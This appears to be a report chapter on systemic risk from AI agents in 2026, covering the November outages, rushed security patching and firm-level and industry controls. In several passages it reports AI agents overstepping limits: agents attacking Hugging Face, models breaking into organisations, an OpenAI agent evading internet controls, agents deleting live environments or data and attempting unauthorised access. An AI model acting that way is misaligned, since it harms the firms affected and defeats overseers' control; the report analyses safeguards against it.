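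Neither of the Amazon incidents linked to AI shows a failure passing from one company's agents to another's. In March, weak limits let one mistake have widespread effects, while the December incident affected only one service in one region. None of these incidents shows herding, which needs no communication. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated by exchanging messages.

These incidents do not show agents at unrelated firms failing together because they share a model, or repairs falling behind because too many firms need help at once. The Observatory is poorly suited to finding simultaneous failures because, to avoid counting an event twice, its method can merge similar posts about the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. If a faulty update made one coding agent delete files at a hundred firms on the same morning, the Observatory might record a single case.

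## The outages of November 2026 and the rush to patch software

Six large organisations serving the United States lost important computer systems between 12 and 17 November 2026, one for almost a day. Many people suspected AI, but Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had the largest failures, deny that it was the cause. A separate claim is that staff at the banks and the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, rushed out patches without enough testing because AI models had found so many software flaws, and that some of the patches broke the systems.

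The dates in the table follow Gulf News' *Microsoft, FAA, and Chase outages highlight vulnerabilities in critical systems*.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause | Who stated it | AI as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook e-mail | Hidden software defect, exposed by extra traffic and reduced capacity | Microsoft | Denied by Microsoft |
| 13 November | US air traffic control network | Incompatible routers that flooded the network with messages | L3Harris, the FAA's contractor | Denied by the FAA |
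| 13 November | Workday's payroll and personnel software, for some customers | None given | – | No specific allegation |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase, with delays for customers of other banks | A software bug in its own hardware systems | Chase | Alleged, indirectly |
| 16 November | United Airlines, for about 90 minutes | None given | – | No specific allegation |
| 17 November | The NSA's classified internal network | Routine maintenance; patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language | The NSA; the director of national intelligence | Alleged, indirectly |

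The list may make the week look stranger than it was. Once flights and e-mail had stopped, journalists had good reason to report problems that might have drawn little notice a month earlier, such as a short fault at an airline or trouble for some users of payroll software. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House hearing on 18 November that he saw no indication that the events were related, according to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* (2026).

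### How Microsoft's e-mail failed

Microsoft's account is the most detailed. Charles Lamanna, an executive vice-president, posted a summary on 16 November, and Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) followed four days later. The trouble began in a gateway, a large group of servers that handles connections to Microsoft 365.

In July engineers began installing a fix that contained a defect on these servers. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains that under certain loads, many tasks queued for the same shared resource, a problem called lock contention, and the server stalled. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines, and it was worse on newer ones with more processor cores. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

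At 01:07 UTC on 12 November an automated system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that also served Exchange Online, its e-mail service. Such moves are routine, but about 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. In a summary relayed in Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*, Lamanna blamed the lost capacity on an unrelated issue from the day before, whereas the final report refers to planned maintenance.

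Fifteen hours later, during peak hours in North America, servers began to stall. Microsoft's traffic management redirected their users to working servers, and the added load stalled those too. Within two hours, more than 80 per cent of the gateway's servers had stopped responding, though El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies that figure only to North America.

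The failure accelerated because each missing server added to the load on the rest. If demand stays the same, losing 14 per cent of servers raises the load on each remaining server by about 16 per cent, even before the Teams traffic arrives. Losing half doubles the load, and losing 80 per cent raises it to five times the usual level.

The ten data centres in the earlier example failed because they had too little spare capacity. In this outage, Microsoft says that the reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and the peak demand were within normal limits even in combination. But the defect had lowered the load at which servers stalled across the whole gateway, so an ordinary load became an overload. Engineers who compared the traffic with the servers' expected capacity would have thought they had enough.

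Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of units so that a problem in one doesn't spread to the rest, but a separate fault, which Lamanna did not describe, let it spread. The gradual rollout of the fix had not revealed the defect, because the conditions that exposed it arose only months later. Knight Capital's staged installation had a similar weakness.

Recovery was slow because the backlog of requests immediately overwhelmed any server that came back. Microsoft determined only at 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, that the problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic. Its usual tools could not quickly undo a change made months earlier, so engineers wrote an update that restored the old code. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to use. They worked on large blocks of servers at a time, in some cases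 more than half a region.

Exchange Online normally keeps trying to deliver a message for 24 hours. Microsoft extended this to 48 hours during the outage, which was a sensible precaution because the main disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft found that no business messages were permanently lost.

IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries. In Britain the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, family doctors' practices and community health services. Some hospitals cancelled operations, and it disrupted urgent cancer referrals. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated losses of about $7 billion, which can only be a rough figure. The outage was much closer to a systemic failure than any known incident caused by AI agents, judging by which services stopped and who depended on them.

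Microsoft said on 13 November that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Outages everywhere*. The company sells AI agents, so it has an interest in saying this, and it had not yet finished investigating. But according to El Cronista the final report also rules out the use of AI tools, and the sequence of events can be explained without AI.

Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, divide the gateway's capacity and change how Teams traffic moves during a failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). These are standard remedies for overload and would be just as useful if AI agents had produced the traffic.

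### The air traffic failure

The FAA's failure also began with routine work. On 13 November, L3Harris was replacing an old copper connection with optical fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The work appeared to cause problems at a site in Amarillo, Texas, where the equipment was about three weeks old, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. An ordinary web server could handle that load, but the FAA's older equipment became unstable, which disrupted radio and radar at 17 of its 22 regional control centres.

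The FAA stopped departures nationwide until 8.15 p.m. Eastern time. L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking the two sites, and the FAA switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. Airlines and other operators cancelled roughly 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA says the stop did not cause all the cancellations.

At a briefing the next day, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Nobody knew the root cause yet, so his denial was weak evidence by itself. It became more credible on 30 November, when L3Harris said that two incompatible types of router had caused the flood and that the recent change from copper to fibre had made it worse.

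The FAA had not independently confirmed L3Harris's explanation when KSL published *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*, and Bedford was due to address the outage before a House subcommittee on 1 December. Antonio Neri, head of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the equipment, disputes part of the explanation. He says the device was not a router, worked as L3Harris had configured it, and had an unnecessary feature switched on, according to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*. Neither company's account involves AI.

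### More flaws and more patches

Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026). AI models can search code for flaws very quickly. Attackers have similar tools, so organisations feel pressure to install each patch, or software fix, before someone exploits the flaw it repairs.

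An increase in the number of fixes can cause more outages even if nobody becomes careless. Suppose each fix has a one in a thousand chance of breaking something, independently of the others. A batch of 170 fixes then has about a 16 per cent chance of causing at least one failure, and a batch of 1,400 has about a 75 per cent chance. Most organisations use only some of the affected products, so their risk would be lower. But if staff have less time to test each fix, each one is also more likely to break something.

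Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws exposed by Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access (CNBC, cited in Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'*, 2026). The contractors increased the workforce for this task by a third. How much the bank's patching work grew is unknown, but an increase anywhere near Microsoft's eightfold rise in fixes would have left much less time for each fix.

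In a statement carried by Republic World's *NSA Internal Network Goes Offline Amid Week Of US System Outages*, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said AI was finding flaws at unprecedented speed. He said the pressure on companies and agencies to patch them at once strained "systems that weren't built to handle that pace of change", but added that investigators still needed to determine what had caused the incidents. His spokesperson went further, telling Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks.

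Wall Street executives and the NSA reportedly told members of Congress much the same in private. The Washington Sun attributed this to three unnamed people familiar with the talks, and Stanciuc notes that her own outlet had not verified it. Tangermann's headline, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026), is therefore overstated, since neither the banks collectively nor the NSA had publicly admitted this.

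#### The NSA and the banks

The best evidence for the claim comes from the NSA. On 21 October the NSA and the FBI warned of critical flaws in PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites, and said organisations should update it immediately or take their systems offline, as DiMolfetta reported in *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI* (2026). Four weeks later the NSA's network went down. Clayton said publicly that patches for the PHP flaws had caused outages, including the NSA's, according to Price and Claman's *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (2026). CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that AI had helped find the flaws.

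That covers most of the steps from AI to outage, but it does not establish that haste caused the outage, since a patch installed without hurry can also break a system. The NSA describes the work as "scheduled routine maintenance". Four weeks is long for an urgent repair, though it may be short for a large classified network.

The evidence about the banks is less clear. Chase blamed a software bug and did not mention a patch, though a patch could have introduced the bug. Bank of America said its systems ran normally on 16 November and that some customers may have had delays when dealing with Chase. Yet its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, later blamed real-time AI cybersecurity patching for recent banking glitches, according to Betz's *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (2026). Moynihan is better placed to know about his own bank than about Chase. It is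 also unclear whether he meant patches for flaws that AI found or patches that AI wrote or installed.

The second reading would give AI a more direct role. *NSA's internal communications system goes down* (Richman and Worcester, 2026) reports a remark by Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, that would do the same. He said a technology expert, whom he did not name, believed AI was behind "all these separate outages" because it rewrites code faster than older systems can cope with. This second-hand opinion conflicts with the detailed accounts of the failures at Microsoft and the FAA. Nikola Banovic, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told FOX 2 Detroit that he did not believe AI played a role in any of the recent cases.

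### Whether the rush will pass

Cliff Steinhauer of the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems. He told Forlini that outages from patches have to be accepted, and compared them to closing a bridge to repair a crack. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, blames them on poor implementation. In his view, the person who approves a patch sees the recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect.

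Both could be right, since a temporary surge can still do avoidable damage. How long it lasts matters. If October was the peak, no new flaws appear, and each month's search removes 20 per cent of the remaining flaws, Microsoft's count would return to 170 in nine or ten months. At 5 per cent a month, it would take almost three and a half years. Nobody knows the true share, and newer models may find flaws that today's models miss. The patches and the growing amount of AI-written code may also add new flaws.

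Patching more slowly has its own risk, because a known flaw left open gives attackers more time. At a House hearing in early December, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said the Fed was working closely with financial firms to understand how they use AI to find and patch flaws, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. A bank that delays a patch to test it properly may prevent an outage, but if attackers exploit the flaw first, the bank will have to explain the delay to its regulator.

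### Why the cause matters

If the claim about patches is correct, the outages could have happened without any AI agent disobeying anyone or even running on the systems that failed. A model found real flaws, as its users wanted, and the damage came from many organisations trying to repair them at once. Testing the model for dangerous behaviour would not have revealed this risk, because the outcome depended on how many engineers its users had and how well they could test patches. The developers of flaw-finding models also bear little of the cost of those engineers or of the outages.

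Even if the claim is wrong, the outages show how fragile the systems that agents are joining are. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that connectors that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's products use Microsoft 365 returned errors during the outage. A firm that had bought agents from both companies as a precaution could have lost access to its e-mail through both at once. Using different models reduces shared errors but does not help when the models depend on the same service.

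If fragile systems caused the outages, the remedy is spare capacity and better isolation, whatever the source of the load. If a surge of patches contributed, it is also worth coordinating when developers disclose flaws and helping smaller organisations test the patches. To measure the surge's contribution, investigators would need to know what each organisation changed before its outage, who or what found the flaw, and how long staff had to test the patch. Neither Chase nor the NSA has published that information.

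## Evidence on checks within a single firm

A firm that uses AI agents can have people approve the agents' actions, release changes gradually, or limit what the agents can access. Regulators and engineers recommend all three, mostly based on experience with other software. Few firms have published how much harm any of these checks prevents when AI does the work.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

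The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published a draft list of such checks on 10 June 2026. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (FSB, 2026) contains 12 practices, which the FSB calls a menu. In its press release, the FSB (2026) says that the practices are not an international standard and that it did not develop them for the recent risks from the most advanced models, though some would also help with those risks.

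The draft suggests that firms define which actions agents are prohibited from taking and which need a person's approval. One or two people might have to authorise payments above a set value, and the agent might have no direct access to the payment system. Firms can also decide in advance what will trigger closer supervision. For example, an agent whose accuracy drops below a limit could need approval before each step. Staff should look for agents that query databases they don't need, and should have a "kill switch" that shuts the agent down or gradually hands its work to people.

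The final version appeared on 15 October. It says that more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report. It also drops the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. For example, an employee asked to free up disk space would know to keep the customer records, but an agent might delete them. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' behaviour can change when they get new tools or prompts, so limits that were once adequate may no longer be.

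A threshold on single payments is easy to get around, even by accident. If payments above $10,000 need approval, an agent stuck in a loop could make a thousand payments of $9,900 and lose $9.9 million without any approval. The firm therefore also needs a cap on total payments.

The draft makes recommendations on human oversight but gives no measurement of how much harm they prevent. The FSB describes assessing agents' performance as an active area of research, because a firm has to judge whether each step was appropriate as well as whether the agent reached its goal. Some banks also seem unsure of their own controls. Stephen T, an independent respondent to the FSB's consultation, cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 American banking professionals, in which 34 per cent named kill-switch protocols as the AI risk area where their institution was least prepared. The survey compares concerns rather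 than testing controls, so a bank whose staff chose kill switches could still have a good one. Still, he reasonably suggests that firms should test these controls as they test disaster recovery.

### Amazon's approval rule and code reset

Human approval can stop a harmful action before it takes effect, which matters most for irreversible actions. It may also help when agents at many firms run on the same model and make the same mistake, because different people check them and some will notice.

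The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon responded to its shop outages of March 2026 by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon denies having introduced such a rule.

Reports based on internal documents also describe a 90-day "code safety reset" of about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it, according to NDTV. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* says the aim was to add "controlled friction" while the company built longer-term safeguards.

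The reset seems better designed than the sign-off rule because it selects changes by what they can break rather than by who or what wrote them. In the one incident that Amazon attributes partly to AI, an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool, but Amazon says no AI wrote the code. A rule about AI-assisted code might have missed that change. A second reviewer of every change to a critical system would have seen it, but might not have noticed that the advice came from an outdated wiki.

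Amazon does not appear to have published any results. Even if outages fell during the 90 days, that would be weak evidence, because the company acted after an unusually bad week, with four severe incidents. If it averages one a week, occurring at random, it would have a week with four or more about once a year by chance, and the following weeks would usually look much better whatever it did. A more convincing test would have introduced the second review on half of the 335 systems and compared them with the rest.

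In October Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) says the revision emphasises outcomes over the choice of tools. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive* reports that the guidelines call measures such as AI use, code changes and code reviews "deeply flawed" when managers separate them from results. Some employees had been running AI tools unnecessarily to raise their usage scores. The warning also applies to safety, since counting reviews will produce more of them but not necessarily more careful ones.

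### The limits of reviewers' time and attention

A sign-off rule takes time from the people who are hardest to replace. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each developer opened about 44 code changes a month. A senior engineer who spent half an hour reviewing each change from four such developers would need about four hours every working day. A senior engineer with other duties would probably spend less time on each change, but the firm would still record every change as approved.

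Direct data on how carefully people read what agents ask them to approve are scarce, but indirect evidence suggests that scrutiny is thin. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without any approvals in over 40 per cent of sessions. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that engineering leaders told the software company Undo that 35 per cent of AI-generated code reached live systems before their teams fully understood it. Neither figure shows how reviewers handle the requests they see.

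The FSB's draft recommends investigating staff who always approve an agent's proposals without changes. But when most requests are harmless, approval rates show little about how carefully someone reviews them. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent and a person who never reads them approves 100 per cent. At 50 requests a day, a dangerous one would appear about once in 20 working days, so it would take many months to tell the two reviewers apart by their approval rates.

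A firm could find out much sooner whether a reviewer catches dangerous requests by planting fake ones, as airports do when they show baggage screeners images of weapons. Twenty would be enough to tell a reviewer who catches most from one who catches hardly any. The test would also show how performance falls as the workload rises, which a firm needs to know before deciding how many agents one person can supervise.

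Firms can also use AI to decide what people should review, which the FSB calls "AI-in-the-loop". This saves time, but the alerts depend on the quality of the AI system that raises them, and that system may share the agents' blind spots.

### Staged release and automatic rollback

Staged release needs little of a reviewer's attention if computers automatically undo any change that raises the number of errors. It mainly addresses common faults. It handles the growing number of AI-written changes better than human review does, because automatically checking twice as many changes takes more computing power but few extra staff.

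paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, a software blog post, collects some of the figures that companies have given. The payments firm Stripe released changes to its payment interfaces 5,978 times in a year, and its systems automatically reversed 1,100 of them, about three a day. Reliability stayed above 99.999 per cent, which would allow about five minutes of failure a year. Stripe did not say how many of the 1,100 were false alarms or how many of the changes AI had written. Its figures show that a firm can reverse nearly a fifth of its releases and still run a reliable service, but not how reliable the service would have been without the reversals.

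The length of each stage matters as much as the number of stages. Amazon's releases take most of a week, while the web-hosting company Vercel releases a change to 5, 10, 25 and then 50 per cent of users for six hours each, reaching everyone after a day. The Azure study recorded a fault that took more than 32 hours to emerge, and that fault would have passed through all four of Vercel's stages unnoticed.

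Firms often apply these precautions to program code but not to settings and data, although errors in those can cause failures just as large. In November 2025 a change to database permissions at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, duplicated entries in a file that other software relied on. The file became too large and crashed the software, causing an outage of nearly six hours. Microsoft's Azure staged its releases but still had an outage of eight and a half hours the month before. Valid settings from a customer had passed through two versions of a control system that had not been tested together.

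Instructions to an AI model are another kind of change that can bypass these checks. In April 2026 Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three changes, including a cut in how much the model reasoned and an instruction to be less wordy. Anthropic said it had tested one of the changes internally for several weeks without seeing worse results, and it promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for such changes. This was a mild common fault, because decisions at one developer made the agent worse for customers in many places at once. Nothing crashed, so a system that reverses changes after crashes would have done little. Staged release will work for agents only if firms can measure the quality of the agents' work quickly enough to compare users who have the change with those who don't.

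Urgent security patches are difficult to release in stages, because every customer who waits remains exposed. The FSB's draft mentions virtual patching, in which a separate filter blocks attempts to exploit a flaw while the program stays unchanged. This gives staff time to test the real patch. The filter can block legitimate traffic, but switching it off is usually easier than removing a faulty patch.

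### Whether AI-written code causes more outages

DORA, a research programme at Google, has surveyed software professionals for years about how their teams deliver software. In its 2024 report, it estimated that a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2 per cent fall in delivery stability, a measure of how often changes need urgent fixes or unplanned rework. In *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 respondents, higher AI adoption was associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability.

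These findings are correlations between people's answers about their own teams, so they can't show that AI caused the instability. Teams under pressure to deliver might both adopt AI sooner and break things more often. But Google sells AI coding tools and had little reason to look for this result. DORA's researchers suspected in 2024 that AI makes it easy to write large changes, which are harder to check. If so, limiting the size of each change might help more than a rule about whether AI wrote it.

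Surveys by companies that sell remedies for these problems give more alarming figures. Undo, which makes debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that 81 per cent said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, and 79 per cent said their release cycles were no faster than before AI.

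The 81 per cent is less informative than it seems, because a large company would probably answer yes even if AI had changed nothing. Suppose a company has four incidents in six months, the same number as before it used AI, and AI now writes half of its code. If AI's code is as reliable as people's, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the four incidents involves AI's code. To measure AI's effect, the survey would need to ask how many incidents there were per thousand changes, with and without AI.

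Undo also reports that 93 per cent of respondents had seen an AI hallucination lead to a wrong diagnosis of a problem. In a cascade, wrong diagnoses would matter more than the number of bugs, because they delay the repair. The figure does not measure how often they happened or how much time was lost.

New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, surveyed 200 engineering leaders in June. Paddo reports that 94 per cent rated AI-written code better than human code at the time of review, yet 78 per cent said they had more incidents traceable to it. Both answers can be accurate. If each AI-written change is 20 per cent less likely to fail but a firm releases twice as many changes, it will have 60 per cent more failures. Reviewers may also miss faults in code because they are impressed by how tidy it is.

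Usage records avoid some of the problems of opinion surveys. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, examined records covering 22,000 developers and found that code changes merged without any review rose by 31.3 per cent. This supports He and colleagues' finding that review has not kept up, but the records do not link unreviewed changes to later failures.

### Limits on permissions

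Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that answers questions about bookings can read the bookings but not change them, and if it starts a helper agent, the helper also gets only the permissions it needs. The FSB's draft also mentions permissions that change with circumstances, so that an agent might have access to a payment system for ten minutes and then lose it. These limits reduce the damage that any single mistake can do. They also make it harder for an attack to spread, because an agent taken over by a malicious message cannot pass on instructions to systems it cannot reach.

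The limit has to be outside the agent. At PocketOS, an access token without permission to delete would have stopped the deletion whether or not the agent followed the safety rules, which were only instructions.

A separate test environment applies the same idea to a whole system. The agent works on a copy, and people check the result before moving it into the live system. The FSB recommends limiting an agent's contact with outside systems until the firm is confident the agent can handle it safely. Separation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a shared internal service. The copy should therefore not share services or credentials with anything important.

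Firms can also make some actions reversible. A deletion can first hide the records and erase them only after 30 days. Engineers redesigning a database can add the new part and keep the old one working until they are sure of the change. Other actions, such as sending an e-mail, can't be reversed, and for payments paddo's only suggestion is to write the correcting transaction in advance.

An agent with narrow permissions has to stop and ask whenever it lacks access. Staff who find this tiresome may grant more access than the task needs, and over time the limits may restrict little in practice. At Amazon Web Services, the engineer using the Kiro agent had broader permissions than expected when the agent deleted a live environment. Published measurements of how much narrow permissions reduce losses from agents are hard to find. A firm could produce such measurements by logging every action that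 its limits block and having staff judge how many would have done harm.

### How good the evidence is for each check

The table sorts the checks by the kind of evidence behind them. It includes checking by other agents, which Kim and colleagues tested in experiments.

| Check | What it mainly limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents check an agent's work | Contagion | Comparison, in laboratory tasks with at most nine agents |
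| Human review of AI-written code | Common faults | Before-and-after data from one company, where reversals did not rise as review coverage fell |
| Staged release and rollback | Common faults | Companies' counts of faults caught, without a comparison group |
| Human approval of agents' actions | Irreversible losses, contagion | Expert opinion |
| Least privilege and separate environments | Blast radius, contagion | Expert opinion and accident reports |
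| Kill switch | Repeated or spreading damage | Expert opinion, with trading halts as the nearest precedent |

A check in the table can be useful even when the evidence for it is weak. Nobody needs an experiment to know that an agent can't delete a database if it has no permission to do so, though it remains uncertain whether firms set such limits correctly and keep them in place. Human approval needs measurement much more than permission limits do, but has had little. Its value depends on attention, which varies from person to person and falls as workload rises.

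### An agent that may delete data

One of the FSB's case studies concerns a large life insurer. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the insurer found in testing that its agents could be manipulated and try to access systems without authorization, and that one tried to delete data files.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's agent removes 200 expired customer accounts every working day. There is a 1 per cent chance each year that it wipes the whole database, which would cost $1 million. There is also a 10 per cent chance that it deletes several hundred live accounts along with the expired ones, which would cost $50,000. The firm considers three checks:

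- A person approves every deletion. The approver would stop 90 per cent of attempts to wipe the database, because such a request looks unusual, but only 20 per cent of the mistaken account deletions, which look like all the others.
- The firm narrows the agent's permission, so it can delete single accounts but not the database.
- The firm keeps a backup that the agent can't reach and regularly practises restoring it. This cuts the cost of an accident by 90 per cent if staff notice in time. They always notice a missing database, but notice missing accounts in time in only 60 per cent of cases.

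| Expected loss per year | No check | Approval | Narrower permission | Tested backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database wiped | $10,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Live accounts deleted | $5,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $2,300 |
| Total | $15,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,300 |

The narrower permission prevents the large accident, and the backup repairs much of the small one. Together they leave an expected loss of $2,300. Adding approval would lower this by another $460 a year, but at 30 seconds per request it would take about 417 hours, saving the firm roughly a dollar for each hour of the approver's time. The firm would do better to require approval only for unusual requests, such as deleting 500 accounts at once. None of the three checks would help if the agent sent the customer list to a stranger. Preventing that would require limits on what the agent can read and whom it can contact.

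These totals assume that no other firm has an accident at the same time. Suppose a faulty model update makes agents at a thousand firms try to wipe their databases on the same morning, and all the firms depend on one cloud provider that can restore 20 databases a day. If the firms have only backups, the last firm waits 50 days, and its backup is worth much less than in the table. If they have only approval, about a hundred databases are wiped, and the provider needs five days to restore them. If they have all narrowed the agents' permissions, no databases are wiped, so the provider's capacity doesn't matter.

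## Evidence on measures that cover many firms

If a thousand firms all narrow their agents' permissions, a faulty model update won't wipe any databases. But firms have too little reason to pay for such controls, because of the same externality that leads them to release too early. Suppose a control costs a firm $30,000 a year and prevents expected losses of $20,000 at the firm itself and $1,000 at each of 50 other firms that its agents can reach. The total benefit is $70,000, but the firm is $10,000 better off without the control. If its agents could reach 100 firms, the benefit to others would double, but the firm's decision would stay the same. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee derive the more general result that firms whose failures can spread to each other underinvest in prevention, and that the shortfall grows in proportion to how far a failure can spread.

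A careful firm also remains exposed to its suppliers. Reed and colleagues point out that no single company controls the whole AI supply chain. In *Agents of change*, a speech given as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) called stronger defences at individual firms essential "but not enough". Most joint measures under discussion come from finance and cybersecurity, where authorities already deal with many firms at once.

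### Restricted first release

Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April 2026. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept it from the public because of the danger. The company gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

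The head start is probably short. Breeden said that openly available models may lag the best restricted ones by only four to eight months, and that people can get round the open models' safeguards. A lag of that length from April would have given attackers a comparable model between August and December 2026.

A fix also doesn't protect users until they install it. If suppliers fix 80 per cent of the flaws in time and a hospital installs 70 per cent of those fixes, 44 per cent of the flaws are still open at that hospital. Publishing a fix helps attackers work out what the flaw was, so users who are slow to install it may be in more danger than before it was published.

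The surge of patches in the autumn suggests that defenders fixed many flaws, although Mythos was not the only source of the surge. Whether defenders gained time is harder to say. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reported on 1 September that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. But according to IMF figures that Vesti.bg relayed in October, in more than 70 per cent of cases in 2026 software suppliers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers used it, up 20 percentage points from a year earlier. Both reports can be true if the IMF counted only flaws that attackers used, because the percentage doesn't show how many such flaws there were. Neither report shows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, or to nobody.

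Restricting one model also leaves attackers free to use others. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-made agent together with Anthropic's publicly available Claude Code to attack South Korean banks.

The main complaint came from those without access. In July, TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026) reported that the restrictions had shut out eurozone banks. European banks and regulators objected and feared that American banks would also be first to test later models. Eurozone banks still benefit when Microsoft repairs Windows, but nobody else will look for flaws in the programs these banks wrote themselves.

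Restricted access may also increase dependence on a few suppliers. The European Central Bank (ECB) noted in November that outsourcing to large technology companies could make banks more resilient, partly because those companies often have privileged access to the newest models, according to Income Magazine's *BCE*. A bank that outsources for this reason gets better protection against attacks but becomes more vulnerable to an outage at its supplier. Developers could reduce the problem by granting access based on how many people depend on each recipient's software, and by including some smaller institutions.

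### Pauses by AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in August and September 2026.

| Company | What it stopped | What came before | End or condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Trial-and-error training of its latest models for deployment | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run of this kind | The same attack | Restarted on 28 August |
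| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests, and its riskier training environments | Its models' break-ins at three organisations | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent evaded internet controls on 20 September | When OpenAI is confident in added safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | None announced at the time |

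The details of the August pauses come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traced it to the agent that got past the controls and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's news about GPT-6.1 Astra.

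A pause stops the activity that caused the trouble and gives engineers time to improve containment. OpenAI's August pauses did not improve containment enough, since another agent escaped its limits 23 days after the largest run restarted. That is only one case, and the escape might have been worse without the earlier work. All but one of the pauses concerned training and testing inside the companies. Customers kept using the agents they already had, so these pauses did little about faults in deployed agents. By contrast, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept a model with a known fault away from customers.

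Rivals kept working, with Anthropic launching Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. A company with a three-month lead loses little by stopping for two weeks, but if it stops for six months, customers may move to a rival whose controls are no better, which would shift the risk without reducing it. Anthropic seems to have reasoned this way in February, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

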